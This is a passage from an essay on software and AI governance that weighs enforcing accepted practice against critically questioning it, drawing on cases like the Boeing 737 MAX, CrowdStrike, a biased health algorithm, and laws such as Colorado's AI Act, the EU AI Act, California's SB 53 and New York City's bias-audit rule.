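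In the first industry, which resembles the CrowdStrike case, enforcement achieves more than raising the standard. A higher standard could even increase failures if it made compliance harder. If the better practice prevented 90% of failures but only half of organisations followed it, 55 failures would remain instead of 52. In the second industry, perfect enforcement would prevent only two more failures a year.

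Becker can accept all of this, because the Code could call for both following accepted practice and questioning it. The two aims also reinforce each other, since a better method prevents more failures when more people use it. In the first industry, raising compliance to 80% prevents 16 failures and improving the practice prevents six, but doing both prevents 24.

Becker has a stronger reply in the 737 MAX case, because the assumption about pilots was itself part of accepted practice. An inspector who enforced the FAA's guidance perfectly would have approved the assumption. Such a mistake can also spread through a whole industry. The NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had relied on similar assumptions in other aircraft, so it recommended that the FAA alert regulators abroad and require manufacturers to re-examine every other airliner type it had certified. When only one company skips a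 precaution, only that company's products lack it, although in CrowdStrike's case that still meant millions of computers.

Critical reflection might have helped both companies. At Boeing, someone could have asked what would make MCAS misfire and what else the pilots would see when it did. At CrowdStrike, someone could have asked why every test had a wildcard in the same field. But CrowdStrike could also have avoided the outage with an ordinary checklist, which is easier to enforce than a habit of asking good questions.

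Two famous failures cannot show how much software harm comes from ignoring recommended practice and how much from flaws in the practice itself. To measure that, researchers would need a representative set of failures and, for each one, a record of what the field recommended at the time and what the developers did. They would also need a rule for mixed cases like the 737 MAX, where the developers followed a bad assumption and left out a good precaution. Even then, the count could easily exaggerate the share of harm from ignored practice, because investigators can spot a missing bounds check by reading the code but have to question the field's guidance to find a flaw in it.

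## Laws that refer to standards and best practice

Without a statute to guide it, an American court treats accepted practice as evidence and decides for itself how much care was due. A legislature can decide in advance what legal effect accepted practice has. It can make accepted practice a minimum duty, or have regulators presume that a firm met its duty if it followed a named standard. It can let a firm that broke the law use its compliance with the standard as a defence. It can also require a firm only to describe the practices it uses. Recent AI laws include examples of each, but only two of the provisions in the table bind anyone today.

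| Law | Role of standards or accepted practice | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | grounds for a presumption and a defence | repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's replacement law | no duty of care for it to satisfy | due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | part of the duty, with a presumption for firms that follow official standards | duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
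| California's SB 53 | something the largest developers must describe | in force since January 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | one kind of audit made compulsory | in force since July 2023 |

### The German three-step scheme

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first construction permit for a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act required only "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology", and a lower court came to think that parliament should have set more concrete safety criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act's wording. The court also distinguished three ways in which a legislature can make a duty keep up with technology.

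1. The law can refer to *generally recognised technical rules*. Officials then need only find out what most practising technicians think.
2. It can refer to the *state of the art*. A method can count before practitioners generally recognise it or confirm it in practice, so officials have to judge disputed methods for themselves.
3. It can refer to *existing scientific knowledge*, as the Atomic Energy Act did. Firms must then keep up with research as well as with products on the market.

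The first step is the lowest because most of the field must accept a method before it counts, and the court noted that this makes the criterion lag behind technology. Schmitz's *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* applies the scheme to computer security. It describes how a precaution begins in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules once it has spread. By then, researchers or vendors may well have something better.

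The ACM's "generally accepted best practices" belong on the first step. Schmitz points out that best practice need not amount to the state of the art, so the word "best" does not place them much higher. An employer that screened job applicants with a language model in late 2025 would have faced different demands at each step.

| Step | What the employer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules | tell the model not to discriminate, and run a simple test with paired résumés |
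| State of the art | run the test with realistic prompts, using methods that researchers had published that year |
| Scientific knowledge | consider correcting the model's internal activations, which customers of the commercial models could not do |

The last row shows why legislators seldom go to the top of the scale. Schmitz reads the third step as covering the latest findings even if nobody can yet put them into practice, which may suit a reactor. The court said that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm grows. This resembles Hand's *P* × *L* but does not explicitly include the burden *B*. European data protection law is less strict, since it requires organisations to consider cost as well as the state of the art. But they must do so both when they design a system and while they run it, so they cannot settle the question once at launch.

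In practice, the steps also overlap. Schmitz says German lawyers presume that national technical standards express the generally accepted rules, unless someone proves otherwise. Yet BSI, Germany's information security agency, told operators of critical infrastructure that they could use such standards to work out the state of the art. An operator could therefore cite the same document for either step.

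### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. It would have required developers, and the businesses that used their systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Following accepted practice would have helped a business in two ways.

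The first was a presumption of reasonable care. A lender, for example, would have qualified for it by having a risk management programme, assessing its system's impact every year, and giving applicants the required notices. To win a case against that lender, the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, would have had to prove that the lender had not taken reasonable care.

The second was a defence for a lender that had already broken the law. The lender had to show that it had discovered and cured the violation through its own testing, an internal review, or feedback it had invited. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. A lender that followed one of these documents but never found its own violation could not use the defence. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry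 that the threat of liability discourages developers from looking for risks, because a lender had to look for problems to qualify for the defence.

Both documents mostly concern process. Under NIST's 2023 framework, an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), sets down what a system is for and whom it might harm ("map"), chooses measures and tests the system ("measure"), and decides what to do about the results ("manage"). NIST says the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, describes a management system in which a firm adopts an AI policy and its own objectives, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, has managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. The firm can pay a certifier to check all this. Neither document sets a maximum error rate or a measure of fairness that a system must satisfy.

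The health algorithm shows how much this leaves open. Its manufacturer could have listed racial bias as a risk, checked that the scores predicted cost equally well for both groups, recorded the good result and passed an audit of its records. NIST's framework does mention "construct validation", checking that a quantity measures what it is supposed to measure. A team that took this seriously would have asked whether cost captured need, but a team could also have written a plausible paragraph about cost without investigating further.

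Colorado's courts will never decide such a case under the 2024 Act because, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) confirms, it never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations", warning of complex compliance and a patchwork of state laws. The legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. xAI then challenged it in federal court, and LawFuel reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April 2026. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. Legislators passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

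The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It requires disclosure and documentation, and gives people certain rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. It drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and sets a maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

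Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) welcomes the removal of "vague standards". But the repeal also removed the presumption and the defence, along with the duty. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects businesses to keep using governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. They may do so, since people can still sue under older laws.

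### The EU's state of the art and its official standards

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, arrange human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. *Article 8*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires them to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in doing so.

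That phrase combines elements of two of the German steps. The Kalkar court valued the state of the art as a criterion because it does not depend on general recognition, but the EU's legislators restored that requirement. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, uses the same phrase for what is currently and generally accepted as good practice, which need not be the most advanced solution. If European judges read the AI Act that way, its minimum will be close to the ACM's. They could instead give more weight to "state of the art" and require a better method that specialists acknowledge but few firms use.

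Most providers will probably look to a *harmonised standard* instead. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request to turn legal duties into technical specifications. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to such a standard meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The presumption applies only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system must show what is wrong with it.

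The legislators wrote in a recital that harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". They may not always do so, because a standard takes years to write and language models change in months. If a standard falls behind, a provider can follow its older method and keep the presumption of conformity until an authority proves its case or the EU withdraws its reference to the standard.

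The European Commission concluded that the goals and definitions of the existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, and asked for a new standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that could have supported a firm's defence in Colorado therefore gives the firm no presumption of conformity in Europe.

This caution takes time, and the standards were late for the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring, benefits and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's reasons were the missing standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes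 significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. So in 2032 an employer could still be using a hiring tool from 2027 whose maker never had to meet the new requirements.

The same regulation did make one useful change immediately. Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which European law protects strictly. Providers and users of any AI system may now process such data, under tight safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. This removes one excuse for not testing, but it explicitly creates no obligation to test systems outside the high-risk category, so firms still decide whether to test those.

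### A duty to describe: California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires less of companies on best practice, but it is already in force, having taken effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The central requirement, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*, is that each company write, implement and publish a safety framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

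A company can meet this requirement by candidly describing weak practices. The requirement does not mandate any particular precaution, and the fewer firms there are at the frontier, the more an industry consensus is just what those firms have agreed to do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the approach as a step back from direct mandates. Because a company must implement its framework, it breaks the law if it publishes a promise and ignores it. This gives the requirement some force, but it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise little.

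In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected on these grounds. It preferred a New York bill, as passed by the legislature, which required reasonable safeguards and so gave the public some recourse against companies without them. It also wanted federal agencies to have the power to turn good industry practices into binding minimum standards. Firms would then have to follow the practices an agency chose, rather than only describe their own.

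Disclosure can still improve practice indirectly. Regulators, researchers, rival firms and lawyers for injured people can compare the published frameworks and see which ones leave out a common precaution.

### New York City's compulsory bias audit

New York City went further and wrote a specific test into law. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of them:

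impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 25% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 20/25 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The city sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 can publish it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, two of the grounds on which applicants are suing Workday.

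An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, but doesn't measure whether it selects the right people. The law covers only employment, but the health algorithm shows what such an audit can miss. On that study's figures, White patients would have had an impact ratio of about 0.65, so an auditor would have reported a bias against them and missed the real fault. In hiring, even a fair tool may get a poor ratio because one group's applicants happened to have less experience.

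Few employers have published even this. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some used no such tool, and others may have decided that their tool did not "substantially assist" anyone, a judgement that the law largely leaves to them. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to reach that conclusion, so the published audits may look better than the unpublished ones.

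The city's enforcement agency did little to check whether employers complied with Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The comptroller's auditors and the agency had reviewed the same 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors found 17 potential violations and the agency found one. A statement from the comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the agency had particular trouble where employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The agency most needed to find these employers. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

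The city required a weak measure and then seldom checked whether anyone used it. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits, but an impact ratio would be no better at detecting a bad proxy label.

### The case for safe harbours, and against them

None of the provisions now in force in California or New York City gives a complying firm much protection if someone sues. Many businesses want that protection, mainly for certainty. In October 2026, Colorado's attorney general tried to reassure them by promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" of the new law. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) replied that such a promise does not bind later decisions and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber represents those who would have to comply, but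 its complaint is fair.

Supporters also expect a safe harbour to spread good practice, because it gives firms that ignore a standard a reason to adopt it. Ohio has had a safe harbour for computer security since 2018. It gives a business a defence against certain claims over data breaches if the business kept a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework.

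The drawback is that a protected firm has less reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an industry has 100 firms, and each firm's product causes $500,000 of harm a year if the firm takes no precautions, $200,000 if it follows the standard, and $120,000 if it also runs a further test. With a full safe harbour, more firms follow the standard, but none run the further test.

| | Standard often ignored | Standard widely followed |
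|---|---|---|
| Firms that take no precautions | 60 | 10 |
| Firms that only follow the standard | 30 | 30 |
| Firms that also run the further test | 10 | 60 |
| Total harm without a safe harbour | $37.2 million | $18.2 million |
| Firms that follow the standard with a safe harbour | 80 | 100 |
| Total harm with a safe harbour | $26.0 million | $20.0 million |

The safe harbour prevents $11.2 million of harm a year in the first industry and adds $1.8 million of harm a year in the second. Real firms might keep running the test to protect their reputation, which would make the safe harbour look better. But the example also assumes that the standard works. A safe harbour for laboratories that followed national guidelines in 2015 would have protected their use of the race multiplier in kidney equations and weakened one reason to replace it.

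The Kalkar court defended vague wording because of this danger, writing that fixing safety in rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". Legislators can reduce the problem by referring to the latest version of a standard, as Ohio does, giving businesses a year to conform to each revision. This helps only if someone revises the standard, and the people best placed to do so often work for the firms it protects.

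Schmitz describes how German law lets industry associations propose security standards for their own sectors, which the authority then approves. The associations' criteria are not always clear, and they have an interest in winning approval for what they already consider best practice. Excluding them would be unwise, since they know most about how the systems work. The EU's committee on AI standards also admits academics and representatives of wider society, and the Commission reviews each standard before it can carry a presumption of conformity. These measures offer some protection, but a company can usually spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than a charity can.

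A further safeguard is to require results as well as compliance. On 2 December 2026 the EU's ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent began to apply. The ban also covers general image generators if they can foreseeably and repeatably make such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to a recital to the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they both match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider that installs every recommended filter therefore can't rely on the filters alone if users still get round them. Legislators could write a similar condition into a safe harbour for hiring or medical tools, but they would first have to choose which result to measure, and Amsterdam's attempt ran into trouble at that step.

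## Critical reflection as a duty

Someone has to notice that a standard is wrong before a legislature or a committee can correct it. Becker wanted the ACM to make every computing professional share that responsibility, but did not explain how a team should question accepted practice or how anyone could tell whether a team had done so.

### What the duty would ask of a team

For the imaginary firm with the app that classifies photographs of moles, critical reflection could mean any of these:

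- *Reviewing its own work.* The team checks whether it did what it meant to do, for example whether any test photographs slipped into the training data.
- *Questioning the field's methods.* The team asks whether a single accuracy figure for all patients is a sensible measure, even though every competitor reports one.
- *Seeking approval from outside.* The team shows its plan to people who gain nothing from the launch, such as dermatologists with many dark-skinned patients, and waits until they are satisfied.

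Good engineers already review their own work, so Becker's proposal would mainly add the duty to question the field's methods. The idea of outside approval comes from a different part of Becker's paper, on intentional harm. The ACM tells people who cause harm on purpose to make sure the harm is ethically justified, and Becker objected that they cannot be the final judges of that. The model for such approval is the research ethics board, which must approve risky studies on people or animals before scientists run them.

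That argument does not fully apply to biased software. The designer of a bomb knows there is a harm to justify, but the makers of the health algorithm apparently did not know that their scores put Black patients at a disadvantage, so they would have had no reason to ask anyone's permission. Outside review can catch such a fault only if every team has to go through it, including teams that expect no trouble. Becker offers a reason for such a broad duty, which is that professionals remain responsible for trying to identify harm they cannot yet see.

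### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "reflective practitioner" comes from Donald Schön, who studied how architects, psychotherapists, engineers and other professionals work. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he attacked the idea that professionals only apply science to problems already defined for them. He argued that much of their skill lies in deciding what the problem is and in changing course when something surprises them. Choosing a training label is one way of deciding what the problem is, because it can turn "who needs a nurse?" into "who will cost the most?" But the cost tool's predictions came out much as its makers expected, so surprise would not have prompted them to change course.

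Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT in the 1980s, was more concerned with habits too familiar to surprise anyone. AI researchers of the time described almost any intelligent action as carrying out a plan, and Agre found that this vocabulary made alternatives hard to think of. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997), he urged people to keep building systems while they examined the assumptions in their field's language. Reading philosophy and social science had given him some distance from those assumptions. He had also written a program with David Chapman that played a video game by responding to the current situation instead of planning ahead. Agre's approach is the most ambitious way of questioning the field's methods, and few project schedules would allow for it.

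In 2005, Phoebe Sengers and colleagues turned related ideas into a method called reflective design. According to *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026), one of its principles is that people should reflect as part of their work, not in a separate session afterwards.

Schön and Agre left most of the reflecting to the professional. In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) examined whose interests the professionals' codes served. They analysed 15 codes on data and AI, ten from associations, including the ACM, and five from companies, and drew on interviews with 30 community organisers. The codes tended to treat customers as if they were the whole of society, and the only noun phrase common to all 15 was "personal data". Washington and Kuo also used the sociologist Howard Becker's observation that people at the top of an institution are heard more easily than people lower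 down, who know from experience how it treats them. They therefore want codes to make professionals accountable to vulnerable people. On this view, a team should hear from people like the benefit recipients on Amsterdam's Participation Council before it has a plan to defend. Analysing the codes' wording identifies whom they leave out, but it can't show how professionals behave.

Christoph Becker's later book, *Insolvent* (2023), also looks outside the profession, arguing that computing needs "critical friends" to understand its effects on justice and the environment. These are disciplines that draw on social theory, feminist thought and systems thinking. The argument strengthens the case for questioning the field's methods, but it does not give the ACM a rule it could check compliance with.

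### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Since 2020, Stanford University has required some of its AI researchers to reflect on their work. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that American research ethics boards consider a study's risks to its participants but not the risks its results pose to society, so they do not review most AI research. Stanford's AI institute therefore agreed to withhold grant money until researchers had completed a separate review.

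1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant proposal, usually about a page long. It describes the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. It also gives principles for reducing those risks and explains how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second part because early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.
2. The institute chooses the proposals that it would like to fund.
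3. At least two academics read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from one to five and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It passes some projects and asks other teams to respond.
5. The discussion continues until the panel is satisfied or, rarely, recommends against funding. The institute makes the final decision.

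The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small projects, it raised a problem that the researchers had not mentioned. The table gives the number of small projects in which the researchers and the panel each raised some of the main concerns.

| Concern | Raised by researchers | Added by the panel |
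|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Errors by the tool or its users | 2 | 4 |

In a survey after the review, 58% of the researchers who replied said it had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if they had to. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, including one whose team reorganised its research question around privacy. Six thought it was too early to name one, five saw no effect, and one said the review might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

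The evaluation could not show that the review made any project safer. Bernstein and colleagues questioned researchers only after the review, had no comparison group, and got no reply from 12 of the small projects. Some researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The panel also accepted promises, such as one from a team working on stress sensors to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. The evaluation did not check whether it did.

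By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter to a federal funding agency from people who run the review. Bias came up in 80% of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The letter gives no figure for how many projects changed as a result, but one of its examples comes close to what Becker wanted. The statement's instructions helped researchers who planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realise that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They proposed some oversight, and the panel asked for more. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and went back to the reviewers, who began work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

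Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still asks applicants for a one-page statement. Stanford University (2023) wrote that several major technology companies were using the review as a model, but did not name them in its summary.

### Impact statements and ethics flags

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried written reflection with much less pressure. In 2020 it required every paper to include a section on the work's possible effects on society, good and bad, but set no standard of quality. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the sections from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, while the paper that introduced GPT-3 had 4,337 words on misuse, fairness, energy use and other effects. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". Authors used words for benefits more often than words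 for harms, and in a survey the paper cites, just under half of respondents had spent less than an hour on the section.

Length is a crude measure, since a new theorem may need only a short statement. Still, many authors evidently did the minimum. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the section with a checklist, whose more specific questions had mixed results. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) examined papers that relied on crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online for pay. The share that disclosed the pay rose from 12% to 54% after the checklist asked about it, though authors can disclose low pay without raising it. The checklist also asked about ethics board review, but the share that disclosed this rose only from 18% to 19%.

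At ICLR, another machine learning conference, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. A later study, *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026), looked for changes in the research itself. It traced 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and compared them with the versions made public afterwards.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
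|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. These figures may understate the effect of the flags, because some authors may have abandoned their projects and some flags may not have deserved a change. They may also overstate it, because some of the 76 papers may have changed for unrelated reasons. Authors receive the flags when most of the work is finished and are no longer under pressure to act on them once the paper is rejected, whereas Stanford's panel comments before the work is funded.

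### Reflection exercises in companies

There is little evidence about how well reflection works inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. It finds that practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems and companies had made responsible AI work more routine, but many practitioners still lacked training and support from their employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments.

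*PerspectiveCoach* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2026) tested one exercise on 18 software developers. Each read a real complaint about the online harassment of Muslim women and restated it several times in their own words, while a chatbot commented on each attempt. The restatements became more faithful, and the developers rated the exercise highly. However, the study measured the developers' words and opinions, not what they went on to build. The exercise also started from a complaint a user had already made, and patients who lost a place to the cost tool could hardly have complained about a label they did not know existed.

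### Would reflection have found the cost label?

The team that built the health algorithm could have asked four questions, all answerable at the time, before it chose cost as its label.

| Question | Available answer | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| What do we want to know, and what are we predicting instead? | Who needs care, and who will cost the most | The two could differ |
| When would a very sick patient cost little? | When the illness is cheap to treat, or the patient doesn't get treatment | Low cost can mean unmet need |
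| Who is most likely to go without treatment? | Among others, Black patients, as earlier research had found | The scores might favour White patients |
| How could we check? | Compare scores with chronic conditions, by race | The fault itself |

A team of statisticians might have answered the second question by saying that some illnesses are cheap to treat, and stopped there. Someone who had studied access to health care would probably have thought of patients who go without care. A team that only reviewed its own work would probably have missed the fault, because its usual checks compared the scores with cost. Questioning the label might have revealed the fault, and an outside reader with a background in health care access would have made that much more likely.

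Adding reviewers helps most when they know different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing the fault. If two reviewers work independently and their chances are unrelated, at least one will catch it 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time. If they share the same training and blind spots, the figure may stay close to 40%.

Stanford's panel did once question a target of this kind. A team planned an AI tutor that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the tutor could succeed by focusing on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglecting those likely to drop out, who are often poorer. This is encouraging, but the panel began its work after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of the health algorithm, so its members had a famous example to learn from. Bernstein and colleagues cite that study when they admit that the panel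 might approve a health care algorithm that turns out to be racially biased.

### Objections to the duty

An employer can check whether a programmer ran a test, but not whether the programmer thought hard about which test to run. Supporters of the duty can reply that serious reflection usually leaves evidence, such as a changed label, a comparison between groups, or a written reason for keeping the original method. Nishi and colleagues showed that outsiders can look for such changes. The reply is weaker for a team that reflected well and found nothing to change, because it could show only a record of its discussion, and a careless team could quickly write a similar record.

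Commercial pressure is a more serious problem. People who doubt a product have to tell colleagues who want to launch it. The reviewers at ICLR lost their influence once they had nothing left to offer, whereas Stanford's panel has influence because researchers need the money. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could similarly make new staff positions depend on a review, but a company that sets up its own review can also weaken it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) warns that a company could use direct funding to influence a board's decisions, and notes that Meta funds the trust behind its Oversight Board several years in advance. Advance funding protects a board's income but does not by itself give the board the power to stop a launch.

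Reflection can also become a form to fill in. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that some researchers already treat ethics approval as a "tick box" exercise. One Stanford researcher said that answering the panel a second time felt like busy work. Others wanted more examples and more specific questions, though one of them worried that the statements would become "template-y". Specific questions help people with no training in ethics, but they are also easier to answer by rote. Dawson and colleagues propose reviewing research afterwards as well as beforehand. For an AI system, a team might have to report error rates for each group after a year. It would have to measure these, so a well-written statement would not be enough, but the system may already have hurt people by then.

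Finally, a professional with a duty to reflect cannot know when they have asked enough questions. A medical researcher at Stanford complained that the panel raised concerns without helping the team to weigh them against the benefits. The ACM could answer that much of its Code already depends on judgement, as does the law's standard of reasonable care. The ACM could also make the duty more definite by requiring a team to write down what its label stands for and name the people for whom the label is most likely to be wrong. The team would then compare groups on the outcome it really cares about, and have someone outside the project read the result. An employer could check each step. These steps would probably have exposed the problem with the cost label, but they would not have settled which measure of fairness Amsterdam should equalise.

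## Stricter professional standards: codes, licences and malpractice

Programmers who ignore a duty to reflect seldom face consequences. Doctors who practise badly can lose their licence or be held liable for malpractice, and some lawyers and engineers want similar penalties for people who build software. These advocates disagree mainly about who should decide what counts as good work.

### Does the ACM's Code change decisions?

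The mildest way to raise the standard is to write a better code of ethics, which helps only if developers act on it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest learned that it was based on the ACM Code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

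Everyone then read 11 short scenarios about matters such as collecting users' data or being honest with a customer. Most were adapted from questions on a programmers' forum. In each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ to a statistically significant degree in any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars meet pollution limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the professionals who had seen the Code, 43% were willing to write such software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

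The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. On a question that split the professionals evenly, it had a good chance of detecting the Code's effect only if the Code shifted answers by roughly 27 percentage points or more. Among students and professionals combined, 56% of those who saw the Code chose the second option on collecting users' data, compared with 42% of the others. Chance could easily produce one such gap in 11 scenarios, but a larger study might confirm it. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the Code's text adds to that message. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline.

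More important for Becker's argument, the scenarios mostly described dilemmas that a developer could recognise. None tested whether the Code helps people notice a fault in a method that everyone uses.

McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Several studies of other groups found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with software developers since 2018. The Code may have had no significant effect because it is too general. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, cites research that found such frameworks often lack guidance people can act on.

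Teaching real cases may work better. When asked afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but a course built around cases like the health algorithm would be easy to try.

### What the ACM can do to a member

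The ACM's ethics committee hears complaints that someone has broken the Code. According to a 2023 article in Communications of the ACM, it receives five to ten a year, of which two to five fall within its remit and include enough evidence to investigate. The ACM has more than 100,000 members, so it investigates at most about one in 20,000 of them a year under the Code. It also receives about 100 complaints a year about plagiarism and other publishing offences, and can act on about 35.

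If the committee finds a violation, the member may agree to improve, or the ACM may restrict the member's dealings with it. The article's examples of sanctions include bans from conferences, journals and reviewing. These bans can badly hurt an academic but hardly affect a programmer at a bank. The ACM cannot compensate a victim, and it keeps most findings confidential. In 2023 it consulted members on disclosing more about serious cases, but a law firm warned it that the risk of defamation suits was "significant".

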